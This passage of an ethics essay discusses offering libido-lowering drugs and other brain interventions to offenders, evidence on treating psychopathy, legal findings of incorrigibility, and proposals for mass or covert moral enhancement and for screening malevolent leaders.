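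One objection is that governments would hand out drugs and stop trying to improve prisons. Dore-Horgan replies that it would be inhumane to deny help to today's prisoners to pressure the government. Another objection is that the offer insults an offender by implying that he cannot reform through reason alone. But a smoker who uses nicotine patches still gives up smoking himself, and Adam would still have to decide to stay out of fights. She also considers a prisoner who would rather reform by his own efforts but feels obliged to accept the drug, and thinks less of himself afterwards. She points out that people have a right to housing support even though accepting it may hurt their pride. The possible harm to a prisoner's self-respect seems a good reason to make the offer tactfully and keep other programmes open.

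A harder problem is that her argument from hope ties the drug to release, which is what worried the Committee for the Prevention of Torture. Denis is serving an indeterminate sentence, so if the drug is his only hope of getting out, he can hardly refuse it.

The answer may depend on why the state is still holding Denis. Suppose he has already served long enough as punishment, and the state keeps him only because he is dangerous. If a drug made him safe, the reason for holding him would disappear, so his release would not be a reward for consenting. The European Court of Human Rights expects states to give prisoners held mainly for public protection a real opportunity to rehabilitate. To keep the choice voluntary, the state would also have to offer Denis other routes to release, such as therapy. And it would need good evidence that the drug makes men like him safer, which it doesn't yet have.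 But if a sentence is purely punishment, taking two years off it is an inducement, because a drug cannot make a past crime less serious.

### Conditions for a fair offer

*Offering neurointerventions to offenders with cognitive-emotional impairments* (2020), a chapter in a book on neurointerventions and the law, argues that the state may offer a neurointervention as a condition of probation, parole or a shorter sentence, provided someone verifies in each case that the offer meets five minimal ethical conditions. It considers forced interventions ethically and practically problematic, with a possible exception for benign ones without side effects. Checking each case makes sense because the same offer can be fair to one prisoner and exploitative for another, depending on his sentence, his prison and his state of mind.

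*The various faces of vulnerability* suggests borrowing further safeguards from European rules on medical research with prisoners. When consent is doubtful, the research must either directly benefit the participant or involve minimal risk and burden. Participants should be able to leave at any time, and an ethics board should approve the project. Taking a drug that suppresses testosterone for years would be more than a minimal burden, so the state would have to show that the drug benefits the man who takes it.

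The right to stop treatment at any time is hard to combine with early release. Suppose a man gets out two years early and stops taking the drug after six months. If he automatically goes back to prison, he can stop only by giving up his freedom. If nothing happens, a prisoner could accept one injection, go home and never have another. Reassessing his risk would be a reasonable compromise, since he may by then have a job, a home and a therapist who helps him. The court should explain this before he agrees, because he needs to know what will happen if he stops.

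### Does consent pick out the right people?

Holmen doubts that consent is required in principle. He compares Helena, who refuses an injection that would prevent multiple sclerosis, with Andy, a repeat violent offender who refuses one that would reduce his aggression. Helena's refusal mainly risks her own health, while Andy's puts other people at risk. Holmen thinks a great enough risk to others may outweigh whatever makes consent valuable. A defender of consent could accept this and still require consent whenever the danger falls below some threshold.

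One objection to forced treatment is that Andy owns his body, while prison changes only his surroundings. Holmen points out that police may also interfere with a suspect's body, for example by grabbing his arm and carrying him out of a courtroom. Another objection is that forced treatment would destroy the public's trust in doctors. Holmen knows of no evidence that it would, and he thinks other measures might restore any lost trust.

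Holmen does find one practical reason to require consent. Most laws that allow or require judges to impose chemical castration treat all serious sexual offenders alike, and many do not require a full psychiatric evaluation. The drugs are unlikely to stop a man who attacks women because he wants to dominate them. He would suffer the side effects without benefit, and officials might release him in the false belief that he was safe. Holmen suggests that requiring consent could reduce such mistakes, because an offender may realise that the drug would not help him.

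Relying on an offender's agreement works only if he has no other reason to say yes. A man who likes hurting women may know that lowering his testosterone won't change that, and still accept the injection to get out two years early. A callous man would probably take any drug on those terms. An offer with no reward would attract fewer men, but a larger share of them would want what the drug does, and their consent would be easier to trust.

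### The programme in England and Wales

England and Wales have a voluntary programme called Medication to Manage Problematic Sexual Arousal. The pilot is due to grow from 10 to 20 prisons in November 2026 and could become widely available by late 2028, according to GBC's *'Constructive discussions' with UK over measures being explored to tackle sexual offences* (2026), which relays a Guardian report from August 2026. Digi24's *Castrarea chimică voluntară pentru infractori sexuali*, based on the same report, adds that the pilot will spread from the south-west of England to the north-west and north-east.

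The programme is for men with persistent, intrusive sexual thoughts or urges. Doctors can offer them SSRIs, including sertraline, to reduce the thoughts, or drugs that lower testosterone, in some cases to the level of a boy before puberty. The disappointing sertraline trial measured violence by impulsive men, so it is little guide to this use. Belinda Winder, a professor who has evaluated the programme, recalls a man who told her a few weeks into treatment that he had managed to follow the plot of a film. Il Giornale's *Dal 2028 farmaci anti-libido ai detenuti per reati sessuali in Gran Bretagna* reports that he had previously spent his time looking for glimpses of women's bodies, and that he no longer wanted those images in his head. His account shows why someone might want the drug for his own sake, though it is not evidence about reoffending.

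Ministers have also considered making chemical castration mandatory for some sexual offenders. Shabana Mahmood, then justice secretary, told Parliament in 2025 that she was looking into whether this was possible. *Pædofile kastreres* (Madsen, 2026) reported in July that the government was still examining the idea and that her successor, David Lammy, stood by the plan to expand treatment. By late August, according to Digi24, ministers were reconsidering whether to pursue Mahmood's commitment, but they still wanted to expand the voluntary programme to help relieve prison overcrowding.

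Winder supports a well-funded voluntary programme and opposes a compulsory one. About 15,000 men are in prison for sexual offences, and she estimates that one in four, or 3,750, might be considered for medication. A compulsory programme would have to screen all 15,000 to find them, which would take a great deal of clinical work and money. Știrile ProTV's *„Castrarea chimică” voluntară ar putea fi extinsă în închisorile din Anglia* also reports that she thinks making unwilling people take medication every day could be extremely ineffective, damage prisoners' trust and lead to abuse.

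Her objection about trust matters most for the man with unwanted urges. Doctors can identify him only if he tells them about his urges, and he may keep quiet if an honest answer could lead to a compulsory injection. Her objection about daily medication is weaker against long-acting injections, which staff can give and record, though they would still have to restrain anyone who resisted.

Winder also dislikes the term "chemical castration" because the effects last only while people take the drugs, according to Babel's *У Британії сексуальним злочинцям пропонуватимуть препарати для зниження лібідо*. A man can therefore change his mind more easily, which makes it harder for the state to rely on his consent to protect the public after he leaves prison.

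Prison overcrowding gives a government a reason to want prisoners to accept anything that might let them out sooner. The programme is officially voluntary, but whether it is voluntary in practice will depend partly on how parole boards treat the men who decline.

### Other countries

Il Giornale reports that Denmark and France use these drugs only with the offender's agreement, and that South Korea was the first Asian country to legalise chemical castration, in a 2010 law. California's penal code also provides for such treatment.

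Sexual assault cases are rising in Singapore. Its home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, told Parliament in a written answer on 8 September 2026 that the country may consider chemical castration if evidence shows that it reduces crime (Lok, 2026, *What is chemical castration?*). Asking for evidence first is sensible, but a good result in men who volunteered for treatment would not show that the drugs work on men who refuse them.

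## Is anyone beyond redemption?

Some offenders refuse every treatment, and others accept treatment and go on hurting people. Someone who calls such a man irredeemable could mean any of four things:

- No known method would change him. This depends on the state of medicine, so a discovery next year could make it false.
- He will never choose to change. This is a prediction about what one man will do with the rest of his life.
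- No possible change would leave someone who was both good and still him. This rules out every treatment that anyone could ever invent, so it goes far beyond the evidence about existing ones.
- He does not deserve forgiveness or a normal place among other people. This is a moral judgement, and it could be true of a man who reformed years ago.

People often confuse these claims. A psychologist reports that a killer did not respond to therapy, a prosecutor tells the jury that he cannot change, and a newspaper says that he deserves no second chance. But the failure is evidence only about that therapy, and perhaps others like it.

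### The Oak Ridge programme

Psychiatrists have made a similar leap about psychopathy. *The Criminal Psychopath* (Kiehl and Hoffman, 2011) describes psychopaths as resistant to most forms of treatment, and in one survey, 90 Swedish forensic practitioners generally agreed that psychopaths cannot change. *Psychopathy Treatment and the Stigma of Yesterday's Research* (Larsen, 2019) argues that this pessimism has little scientific support. Larsen thinks the most influential evidence for it is a study of Oak Ridge, a maximum-security hospital in Ontario.

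Until the 1960s, staff at Oak Ridge mainly tried to keep their patients quiet. In 1965 the superintendent hired a psychiatrist, Elliott Barker, to set up a therapeutic community, in which patients share decisions and take responsibility for one another's recovery. Former patients later sued. According to the trial judgment, *Barker v. Barker* (Morgan, 2020), Barker and the superintendent lacked the resources for ordinary psychotherapy, and the superintendent wanted to give people who had no hope of leaving custody a chance of release.

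*Psychopathy, Treatment Involvement, and Subsequent Violence Among Civil Psychiatric Patients* (Skeem, Monahan and Mulvey, 2002) describes a programme in which groups of naked patients spent up to two weeks in a "total encounter capsule", where staff fed them through tubes in the walls. Psychopathic patients received LSD, alcohol and other drugs that were supposed to break down their glibness and hostility and make them more anxious and dependent on others. Patients ran most of the programme themselves and could not drop out. Few researchers have come closer to testing drugs on people like the callous man, but nobody could separate the drugs' effects from those of the capsule.

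*Evaluation of a Maximum Security Therapeutic Community for Psychopaths* (Rice, Harris and Cormier, 1992) compared 176 men who had spent at least two years in the programme with untreated offenders of similar age, criminal history and offence, most of whom had gone to prison. The researchers identified psychopaths with the Psychopathy Checklist, on which an assessor scores each of 20 traits, such as lack of remorse, 0, 1 or 2. Clinicians usually set the cutoff for psychopathy between 25 and 30 points. The follow-up lasted more than ten years on average.

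| Group | Committed any new offence | Committed a violent offence |
|---|---|---|
| Treated psychopaths | 87% | 77% |
| Untreated psychopaths | 90% | 55% |
| Other treated men | 44% | 22% |
| Other untreated men | 58% | 39% |

The programme seemed to help ordinary offenders but make psychopaths more violent. Rice and her colleagues speculated that the programme, which was meant to teach empathy, had taught psychopaths how to manipulate people.

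This striking difference rests on few people. Only 46 of the treated men counted as psychopaths, so the gap between 55% and 77% amounts to about ten men. Researchers also matched the groups afterwards instead of assigning men to them at random. During the programme, staff disciplined and secluded psychopaths more often than other patients, and men who were punished more in this way were more likely to reoffend. According to Skeem and colleagues, nobody seems to have worked out how much of the result this explains. Jim Motherall, a former patient whom Larsen quotes, gave the simpler explanation that he left in 1976 hating the staff and unable to control his anger. He then committed several violent crimes.

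An appeal court overturned an early ruling in the patients' favour, but after a full trial Morgan found two psychiatrists and the Ontario government liable to 28 former patients. He held that degrading the patients was "part of the design" (northeastNOW, *Psychiatrists, Ontario government liable for horrific patient abuse*, 2020). In July 2022 the province's Court of Appeal awarded them between $1,000 and nearly $3 million each (Szigeti, *Behind locked doors*, 2022). If men left a brutal prison more violent than they entered it, most people would blame the prison, and we have little more reason to blame psychopathy for the results at Oak Ridge.

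Larsen says that nobody cites any other evidence that treatment makes psychopaths worse. But Skeem and colleagues describe a second study, in which Robert Hare, who wrote the checklist, and others studied 278 men in seven English prisons. Among men who scored high on the checklist's emotional and interpersonal traits, such as superficial charm and manipulativeness, 86% of those who took short courses in anger management and social skills reoffended, compared with 59% of those who didn't. This result is hard to interpret too, because educational and vocational courses showed a similar pattern, and a vocational course seems unlikely to teach people how to exploit others. Perhaps the manipulative men who signed up for courses were already more dangerous than those who didn't.

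### Do psychopaths respond to better treatment?

The most encouraging results come from young offenders. Caldwell, Skeem and colleagues (2006), in *Treatment Response of Adolescent Offenders With Psychopathy Features*, studied 141 boys with high scores on a youth version of the checklist. Fifty-six took part in an intensive programme at the Mendota Juvenile Treatment Center in Wisconsin, and the other 85 received the usual treatment in ordinary juvenile institutions. Over the next two years, the boys given the usual treatment were more than twice as likely as the others to commit a violent offence.

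Boys were not randomly assigned to Mendota. Caldwell and colleagues adjusted for this, but the groups may have differed in ways they could not measure. CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice service that rates crime programmes, also notes that the groups did not differ significantly in overall offending. The treated boys may have kept breaking the law but in less harmful ways, which would still have greatly benefited the people they would otherwise have attacked.

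There is much less evidence on adults. *Treatment of youth and adults with psychopathic traits detained in forensic settings* (Ribeiro da Silva, Maçãs de Carvalho and Garofalo, 2024) searched for studies that compared specialised therapy with the usual treatment and found five, covering 653 young people but only 64 adults. Therapy could reduce reoffending in young people. In the one study of adults, it made later offences less serious but did not reduce reoffending. Only two studies measured psychopathic traits, both in young people, and only one of those found an improvement.

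Randall Salekin reached a more optimistic conclusion in an older and broader review of more than 40 studies. He found that 62% of treated patients improved, compared with 20% in control groups. But Skeem and colleagues point out that many of these studies defined psychopathy loosely, sometimes as little more than juvenile delinquency.

Better experiments exist for antisocial personality disorder, a diagnosis based mainly on a long history of antisocial behaviour. Up to 90% of offenders meet its criteria, whereas 30% or fewer count as psychopaths. *Mentalisation-based treatment for antisocial personality disorder*, a 2025 trial, randomly assigned 313 men on probation in England and Wales to ordinary probation, either alone or with a year of therapy. The therapy taught them to understand their thoughts and feelings and control their harmful effects. At 12 months, the average aggression score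 was 90 in the therapy group and 186 in the group on ordinary probation. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than the Mendota study, but many of these men were probably not psychopaths, and all had agreed to take part.

Treatment can therefore make some psychopaths less violent, though it may still be true that no known method would make a callous adult care about other people. The lack of evidence is partly a result of pessimism about treatment. Prisons and hospitals often use a high checklist score as a reason to keep someone out of treatment, so researchers have few treated psychopaths to study. Other people then cite the lack of successful studies as proof that psychopaths cannot change.

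### A man who will not choose to change

Hervey Cleckley, an American psychiatrist whose 1941 book shaped modern ideas of psychopathy, noticed that his psychopathic patients, unlike his other patients, saw nothing wrong with their own attitudes. This is a good reason to think they won't ask for help, but it is weaker evidence that help would fail, because people who start therapy for bad reasons sometimes change anyway.

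Callous people may also be capable of more empathy than they usually show. *Can psychopaths change?* (Gillespie, 2026) describes a 2013 study in which researchers scanned the brains of criminal psychopaths while they watched videos of people in pain. They did not automatically respond with empathy, but when the researchers told them to feel what the people in the videos were feeling, their brains responded much like other people's. This doesn't show that they cared about the people in pain, since a torturer may also imagine his victim's pain vividly. Still, if the finding holds up, some callous men lack empathy partly because of what they choose to attend to, and they could choose differently.

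*Responsibility and the Limits of Evil* (1987), by the philosopher Gary Watson, discusses a man whose choice seemed final. Robert Harris, who is unrelated to the philosopher John Harris, killed two teenage boys in California in 1978 after taking their car, and then ate what was left of their lunch. He showed no remorse, and other prisoners on death row disliked him. Watson then describes Harris's childhood. His father beat him, his mother rejected him, and other inmates raped him in a youth prison when he was a teenager. His sister remembered him as an affectionate small boy.

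Watson does not conclude that Harris was blameless, because Harris seems to have understood morality and rejected it. But readers who are horrified by Harris also pity the child he was, and some suspect they would have turned out no better with the same childhood. Watson sees blame partly as a way of asking someone to recognise what he has done. That makes it strange to blame a man who has stopped listening, even though his refusal to listen is part of what makes him so bad.

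Harris's childhood helps to explain his cruelty, but it doesn't show that the cruelty was permanent. If anything, it suggests that he could once have been different. California executed him in 1992, when he was 39, so nobody can know whether he would have changed as he grew older.

Jeffrie Murphy took a harsher view of psychopaths in *Moral Death* (1972). He argued, roughly, that moral rights belong to people who can accept obligations to one another. A psychopath feels no guilt and gives no weight to other people's claims, so he is outside the moral community and cannot demand its members' rights. On this view his moral position is something like an animal's, though it might still be wrong to treat him cruelly.

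Murphy moves from a fact about what someone cares about to a judgement about how others may treat him. Some people with severe intellectual disabilities will never be able to accept obligations, and few of us would conclude that they have no rights. If psychopaths had no rights, the Oak Ridge patients could not have complained that the capsule violated their rights. And the checklist runs from 0 to 40 with no sharp boundary, so it would be a strange way to decide who has rights.

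Murphy called his essay Kantian, but Kant was more hopeful about bad people. In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), he describes a bad person as someone who puts his own wishes before morality and obeys it only when it doesn't get in their way. To become good, he needs what Kant calls a revolution in his disposition, in which he decides to put morality first. His conduct can then improve gradually. Better habits alone would not cure him, because he might adopt them out of self-interest. Kant thinks this revolution must be possible for everyone, because everyone has a duty to become good and nobody can have a duty to do what he cannot do.

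This argument is most convincing for someone like the ruler, who knows his duty and ignores it. It is less convincing for a man who cannot grasp moral reasons, because Murphy could deny that he has the duty. Even if Kant is right, a man could be free to reform on every day of his life and still die unreformed. It would then be true that he was never going to change, but nobody could have known it in advance. Kant thought people could not be certain even of their own change of heart.

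### Incorrigibility in court

Judges have to make decisions that depend on such predictions. The Marshall Project (2025) reports that the psychopathy checklist has influenced whether some prisoners in the United States get parole and whether others face the death penalty.

The US Supreme Court has considered the question mainly in cases about young offenders. In *Miller v. Alabama* (2012), it held that a state may not make life imprisonment without parole mandatory for people who were under 18 at the time of the crime. The majority reasoned that young people are more capable of change than adults, and that it is hard to tell passing immaturity from the rare case of irreparable corruption. In *Montgomery v. Louisiana* (2016), the court described the rare cases as "permanent incorrigibility". Many lawyers took this to mean that a judge had to find a young offender permanently incorrigible before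 imposing the sentence. But in *Jones v. Mississippi* (2021), which concerned a man who had killed his grandfather at 15, the court decided that no separate finding was necessary. The judge only had to be free to consider the offender's youth and choose a lesser sentence.

Nobody can reliably find that a boy will never change. A judge knows what he did and how he has behaved since, but has to guess what he will be like at 50. So this finding can hardly be the reason for refusing him parole for ever. A judge could instead say that he deserves to die in prison whatever he becomes, but no psychologist's forecast can support a judgement about what someone deserves.

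European judges have dealt with this uncertainty by requiring states to review life sentences. In *Vinter and Others v. United Kingdom* (2013), three murderers challenged sentences meant to keep them in prison until they died. The European Court of Human Rights held that a life sentence is inhuman unless the prisoner has some prospect of release and the state can review whether he has changed enough that there is no longer a good reason to hold him. It found support in international law for a first review after no more than 25 years. Judge Ann Power-Forde described this as a "right to hope", reasoning that even people who have done terrible things remain able to change. The right guarantees only a review, so the state can keep holding a prisoner who is still dangerous.

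A review tests the prediction that a prisoner will never change. If a court wrongly makes that prediction about a boy and locks him up until he dies, without review, nobody may ever discover the mistake. Reviews also allow for new treatments, since a prisoner whom doctors cannot help today may respond to a drug invented in twenty years. But a prisoner can show that he has changed only if he has had the chance to change. A man whose high checklist score has kept him out of every programme will have little evidence of change to give the board.

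Boards also need to be careful about treating good behavior in therapy as evidence of change. Skeem and colleagues describe a study by Seto and Barbaree of 283 imprisoned sex offenders in group therapy. Men who scored higher for psychopathy and behaved well in therapy were more than five times as likely to reoffend seriously as the other men. These men may have been good at telling therapists what they wanted to hear. The study suggests that boards should look for evidence from outside therapy, though it doesn't show that therapy made the men worse, because it had no untreated group.

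### Could some change of the brain make anyone good?

Someone who believes in brain intervention might think all this pessimism is beside the point, for the following reason:

1. A person's character depends on his brain.
2. Good people exist, so some arrangements of a human brain make a person good.
3. In principle, any human brain could be rearranged in one of these ways.
4. Therefore some change to the brain would make anyone good.

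Most people who think the mind is physical would accept the first step, and the second is hard to deny. The third is only that the change is possible, so someone could accept it without having any idea how to bring the change about.

The conclusion could mean that surgeons could build a good person out of the ruler, or that the ruler himself could become good. The argument proves only the first. Suppose surgeons turned his brain into an exact copy of a kind nurse's, including her memories of school and her love for her children. The person who woke up would be good, but on any psychological theory of identity, the ruler would no longer exist, so he would not have become good.

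Showing that the ruler could become good requires finding a change that makes him good and preserves enough of him. Such a change probably exists for almost everyone. The ruler could lose his love of power and come to care about his subjects, but otherwise stay nearly the same.

The hardest case would be a man whose cruelty shaped most of his other traits, so that he would have little in common with the good person he became. Even he could keep his memories, although he would feel differently about them. It is therefore hard to defend the claim that no possible change could make someone good and leave him the same person, and a failed treatment is not evidence for that claim. This does not mean that anyone knows how to make such a change.

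### Does he have to be sorry?

Someone could become good and remain the same person without being redeemed. Suppose surgeons make the believer kind and also erase his memory of the killings. He gets a job in a hospital, and his patients love him. He may be a good man and the same man, but redemption usually involves facing up to what one has done, and he doesn't know that he killed anyone.

Suppose a journalist then shows him the records. He could reply that the killings have nothing to do with the man he is now. Or he could accept that he killed those people, look for their families and ask what he can do for them. It would be natural to call him redeemed only in the second case. He does not remember the killings, so redemption may not require memory, but he does have to take responsibility for them as his own.

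If surgeons leave a murderer's memory alone, it is hard to see how he could be good without remorse. A man who cares about other people and knows that he murdered some of them will be appalled at himself. If he feels nothing, his doctors should suspect that the treatment has failed. Giving him a drug that made him feel guilty would not solve the problem, because he could feel wretched without understanding why the killings were wrong.

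Even if he deserves no credit for remorse that surgeons made possible, he killed those people, so the remorse is fitting.

Making the believer good might therefore be extremely cruel to him. He killed with a clear conscience, but after the operation he would have to live with knowing that what he did was wrong. His doctors might be tempted to remove the memories out of kindness. The victims' families would have a strong reason to object, because he could then no longer tell them where the bodies are.

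### What should happen to a resurrected Hitler?

Even a man who is truly sorry may not deserve forgiveness. Users of the online forum LessWrong debated an extreme case under Raemon's post *Universal Love Integration Test: Hitler*. In the scenario, a future civilisation with almost unlimited energy could bring the dead, including Hitler, back to life in simulated worlds, most of them wonderful places to live. Raemon's first thought was to give Hitler a world that was deliberately not a paradise and to cut it off from everyone else's.

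One reader thought it would be pointlessly cruel to deny Hitler a paradise. Hitler chose neither the genes nor the environment that produced his brain, and anyone with the same ones would have done the same things. Punishment is useful only if it changes someone's behaviour or deters other people, and a civilisation that could prevent all harm would not need it.

Another reader objected that people help to shape their own brains. Someone who notices that he is brooding on a bad memory can pick up a guitar instead, and over time such choices change how he thinks. The reader argued that Hitler made the wrong choices for years, so he was responsible for what he became. The first reader then asked why some people make better choices than others. That reader had deliberately become a nicer person, but only because of an unchosen open temperament and a book that happened to encourage it in childhood.

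Both have a point. Hitler's choices were real and helped to make him what he was, but if we trace them back far enough, we reach causes he did not choose. They disagree about whether this matters. Frankfurt holds that it makes no difference how a man came to have his desires. Someone who agrees with him can accept everything the first reader says about genes and environment and still think Hitler deserves to suffer.

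If the first reader is right that nobody deserves punishment, it doesn't follow that Hitler deserves forgiveness. People forgive wrongs that they blame someone for. If nobody deserves blame, there is nothing to forgive, and the civilisation only has to ask what would be best for everyone. Hitler's happiness would then count, along with everyone else's happiness and safety.

There are still good reasons to keep Hitler apart from other people. Raemon was willing to accept that denying him a paradise might be pointlessly cruel, but still wanted to separate him until he could be trusted. Hitler was good at winning followers and might do it again. The first reader agreed that this was a difficult problem, and added that even a reformed Hitler might make other people unhappy by his presence. Raemon also pointed out that energy would be limited in practice, and that it seemed reasonable to give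 priority to people who had not created death camps.

Someone who thinks that Hitler does deserve punishment has to decide how much. If he deserves 20 years for each of the roughly six million Jews whom the Nazis murdered, his sentence would be 120 million years. In a world where nobody has to die, that sentence would eventually end, and a longer one for each murder would only postpone his release. Anyone who wants to punish him forever has to argue that a finite number of murders deserves an infinite punishment, which is much harder than arguing that it deserves a terrible one.

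Hitler could serve the whole sentence and still not be forgiven. His victims would be free to forgive him, but they would not owe it to him, however much he had changed. A man who has stolen a bicycle, apologised and returned it can also hope for the owner's forgiveness but not demand it, so having no right to forgiveness does not by itself put Hitler beyond redemption. In our world, most of the people who could forgive him are dead, and it is doubtful that anyone else can do it for them. In Raemon's future, they could come back too, and he could ask them to forgive him.

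## Could brain intervention stop tyrants?

During the Second World War, the American chemist Stanley Lovell tried to change Adolf Hitler with hormones. Lovell was chief scientist of the Office of Strategic Services, the forerunner of the CIA, and believed Hitler was close to the line between male and female. *The Bizarre Ways America's First Spy Agency Tried to Overthrow Hitler* (Kean, 2019) reports that Lovell bribed a gardener to inject female hormones into Hitler's beets and carrots. The plan failed, and Lovell later assumed the gardener had kept the money and thrown the syringes into a thicket.

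Lovell wanted to humiliate Hitler by making his moustache fall out and his voice rise to a soprano. A British version of the story gives the plan a more moral aim. Time's *New Book* quotes Brian Ford, a professor at Cardiff University, who says that the Allies planned to smuggle oestrogen into Hitler's food to make him less aggressive. The evidence for both versions is thin, and nobody has shown that Hitler ate any of the treated food. Time mentions declassified documents but identifies none, and the American version seems to rest mainly on Lovell's account of his own scheme and his guess about how it ended.

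The hormones probably would not have made Hitler kinder. Oestrogen lowers testosterone in men, as does degarelix, and degarelix did not improve empathy even in men who had asked for help. Hitler also killed by giving orders, which he could have kept doing while on the hormones.

The plan illustrates the practical difficulty of treating a tyrant. A court can order an offender to take a drug because the state is stronger than he is, but Hitler controlled the courts, the police and the hospitals. Anyone able to force treatment on him could have arrested him instead. A ruler in office can therefore be treated only with his agreement or in secret. The alternatives are to treat him before he gains power or after he loses it, or to treat the whole population so that nobody becomes a tyrant.

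### Would everyone have to be treated?

When Persson and Savulescu argued in 2008 that humanity urgently needs moral enhancement, they had whole populations in mind. Harris sets out their argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. It is easier to harm people than to benefit them to the same extent.
2. Scientific progress makes it possible for small groups, or even one person, to harm millions, for instance with nuclear or biological weapons. Cognitive enhancement would speed this progress up.
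3. In a huge population, a few people are bound to be immoral enough to want to do so, unless humanity becomes much more moral.
4. No moral enhancement powerful enough to prevent this exists, or is likely to exist soon.
5. Scientific progress is therefore in one respect a bad thing, and making people cleverer before making them better adds to the danger.

The danger grows as more people gain the means to kill millions. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million would do so if he could. If 10,000 people have the means, there is about a 1% chance that at least one of them is such a person. If technology gives 10 million people the means, there will be about ten. A treatment that cured nine of the ten would still leave one who might kill millions.

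The ten would also be unlikely to volunteer. Persson and Savulescu concluded that safe moral enhancements should be obligatory, like education or fluoride in the water, because "those who should take them are least likely to be inclined to use them" (quoted in BioEdge's *Mandatory moral enhancement may be needed to avert Apocalypse*). Both authors have since moved away from compulsion, according to *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement*.

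Several critics think Persson and Savulescu's argument would also hold back moral enhancement. Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, points out that moral enhancement may depend on the scientific progress they fear. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, agree, and add Harris's objection that the proposal could delay research that saves lives. Carter and Gordon (2014), in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, doubt that anyone could pursue either cognitive or moral enhancement without the other, because thinking well partly depends on certain moral goods. Persson and Savulescu can accept much of this because they claim only that progress is bad in one respect, so they could still support the research that moral enhancement needs.

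Harris objects that stupid or incompetent people, as well as wicked ones, are dangerous if they have access to terrible weapons. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu agree, and reply that moral enhancement is necessary to remove the danger but may not be sufficient.

A tyrant, unlike a lone terrorist, needs thousands of people to obey him. Treating everyone might stop him even if he escaped treatment himself, because his soldiers might refuse to shoot. But it could also help him. If SSRIs make people less ready to object to unfairness, as one experiment suggested, a population that took them might be less violent but also less likely to rebel.

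### Who would enhance the enhancers?

Persson and Savulescu say that people's moral deficiencies prevent them from making the right decisions about problems such as global warming and weapons of mass destruction. Andersson (2014), in *Moral Enhancement Won't Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To*, objects that people with the same deficiencies would have to invent the treatment, decide what counts as an improvement and get everyone to take it.

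This objection isn't fatal, because flawed people can make rules that restrain them later. A man who drinks too much can ask his wife to hide the whisky, and politicians who might one day take bribes can vote for a law against bribery. This reply works for people who know what is right without doing it, but people who are mistaken about what is right would build their mistake into the treatment.

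Persson and Savulescu's proposal also assumes that the people in charge want to become better. A dictator's health ministry could define morality as loyalty and treat everyone except him and his guards. A more powerful treatment would give him more reason to seize it. The proposal is therefore most dangerous where tyrants rule and safest in countries that already have honest officials and independent courts.

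Even honest officials could do harm with moral enhancement. Torres (2017), in *Moral bioenhancement and agential risks*, argues that it could make some malicious people considerably more dangerous and others less so. More empathy might stop a man who kills for money. But if someone believes that life contains so much suffering that human extinction would be a mercy, more compassion would give him a stronger motive to bring it about. The believer would probably also become more dangerous. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* warns that greater empathy may make people treat their own group better and retaliate more harshly against outsiders.

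Torres concludes that moral enhancement should be either compulsory or unavailable to the public. But a compulsory programme would also include people whom it made worse. That seems a reason to make enhancement unavailable, at least until doctors can identify those people.

### Treating people in secret

Parker Crutchfield, the philosopher who warned that moral enhancement can kill, has also argued that if moral enhancement ought to be compulsory, it ought to be covert. He regards it as a public health measure. Secrecy has some advantages, because officials who put a drug in the water don't have to force anyone into a clinic or punish people who refuse, and nobody is shamed by being singled out as immoral.

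But people cannot object to a treatment they don't know about. A woman who became listless would not know that the water was the cause, and her doctor could not advise her to stop drinking it. Voters could not end the programme, courts could not review it, and a later government could secretly change the drug. Sparrow's worry about unchecked power applies fully here, because the secrecy is meant to avoid resistance.

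Secrecy is easier to defend when the target is one tyrant in wartime. An army may kill an enemy commander, so the Allied plan to put oestrogen in Hitler's carrots looks like a lesser wrong. First Things, which sees no justification for morally enhancing people today, treats the plan as a desperate measure for desperate times, but asks why agents who could reach his food did not try to kill him instead. Mental Floss' *The Time the Allies Tried to Disarm Hitler With Female Sex Hormones* gives the usual answer, that Hitler had food tasters whose deaths would have revealed a poison, whereas oestrogen is tasteless and works slowly. But the tasters, who had not ordered any massacres, would have swallowed the oestrogen too.

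Secretly treating a dictator's brain could also endanger everyone else. Some Parkinson's patients became more impulsive after doctors stimulated their brains. If the treatment had the same effect on a cruel but cautious dictator with nuclear weapons, he might become more dangerous, and his enemies would have no doctor near him to notice the change.

### Malevolent people in power

It would be safer to keep such people out of office. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) discusses how to do this. It defines malevolent people as those with very high levels of at least some of the four overlapping traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad: psychopathy, narcissism (an inflated sense of one's importance and a need for admiration), Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends, with indifference to morality) and sadism (taking pleasure in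 other people's pain). Everyone has these traits to some degree.

Their main historical cases are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims and made their loved ones watch. Mao enjoyed watching torture. After the 1944 plot to assassinate him, Hitler had the conspirators hanged with piano wire and, according to his minister Albert Speer, watched the film of their deaths again and again. All three promoted their own personality cults.

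Althaus and Baumann admit that such cases could mislead, because historians look harder for signs of cruelty in a leader who killed millions and may overlook the same signs in one who did good. They also cite a study that doesn't depend on notorious tyrants, in which Gallagher and Allen found that US presidents who scored higher for altruism were less likely to use military force. But presidents answer to voters and courts, and the study shows only a correlation.

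Malevolence has no established treatment, so Althaus and Baumann concentrate on detecting it. The people who worry them most seldom see a psychiatrist. Hare's psychopathy checklist combines traits such as cruelty, manipulativeness and lack of guilt with others such as impulsiveness and unrealistic goals. Someone with the first group of traits but not the second may be especially dangerous, because he can plan for years and stay out of prison. Observers are also easy to fool. Churchill, for example, said that Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler, but did not think that he himself was wrong about Stalin.

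### A test that nobody can fake

A clever candidate can lie on a questionnaire. Althaus and Baumann therefore want "manipulation-proof" measures, although they accept that none exists yet. Former colleagues could rate the candidate, but he may have charmed or bribed them. Brain scans might be harder to cheat. A scan might show that he felt pleasure, or no distress, when he saw someone in pain.

The scans have problems too. Researchers would need examples of malevolent brains to develop the test, and most would come from people with a diagnosis, who are unlike the cunning people the test is meant to catch. An ambitious candidate might also be able to cheat by deliberately empathising during the scan, without being told to. In the study where criminal psychopaths watched videos of people in pain, their brains responded much like other people's once the researchers told them to empathise.

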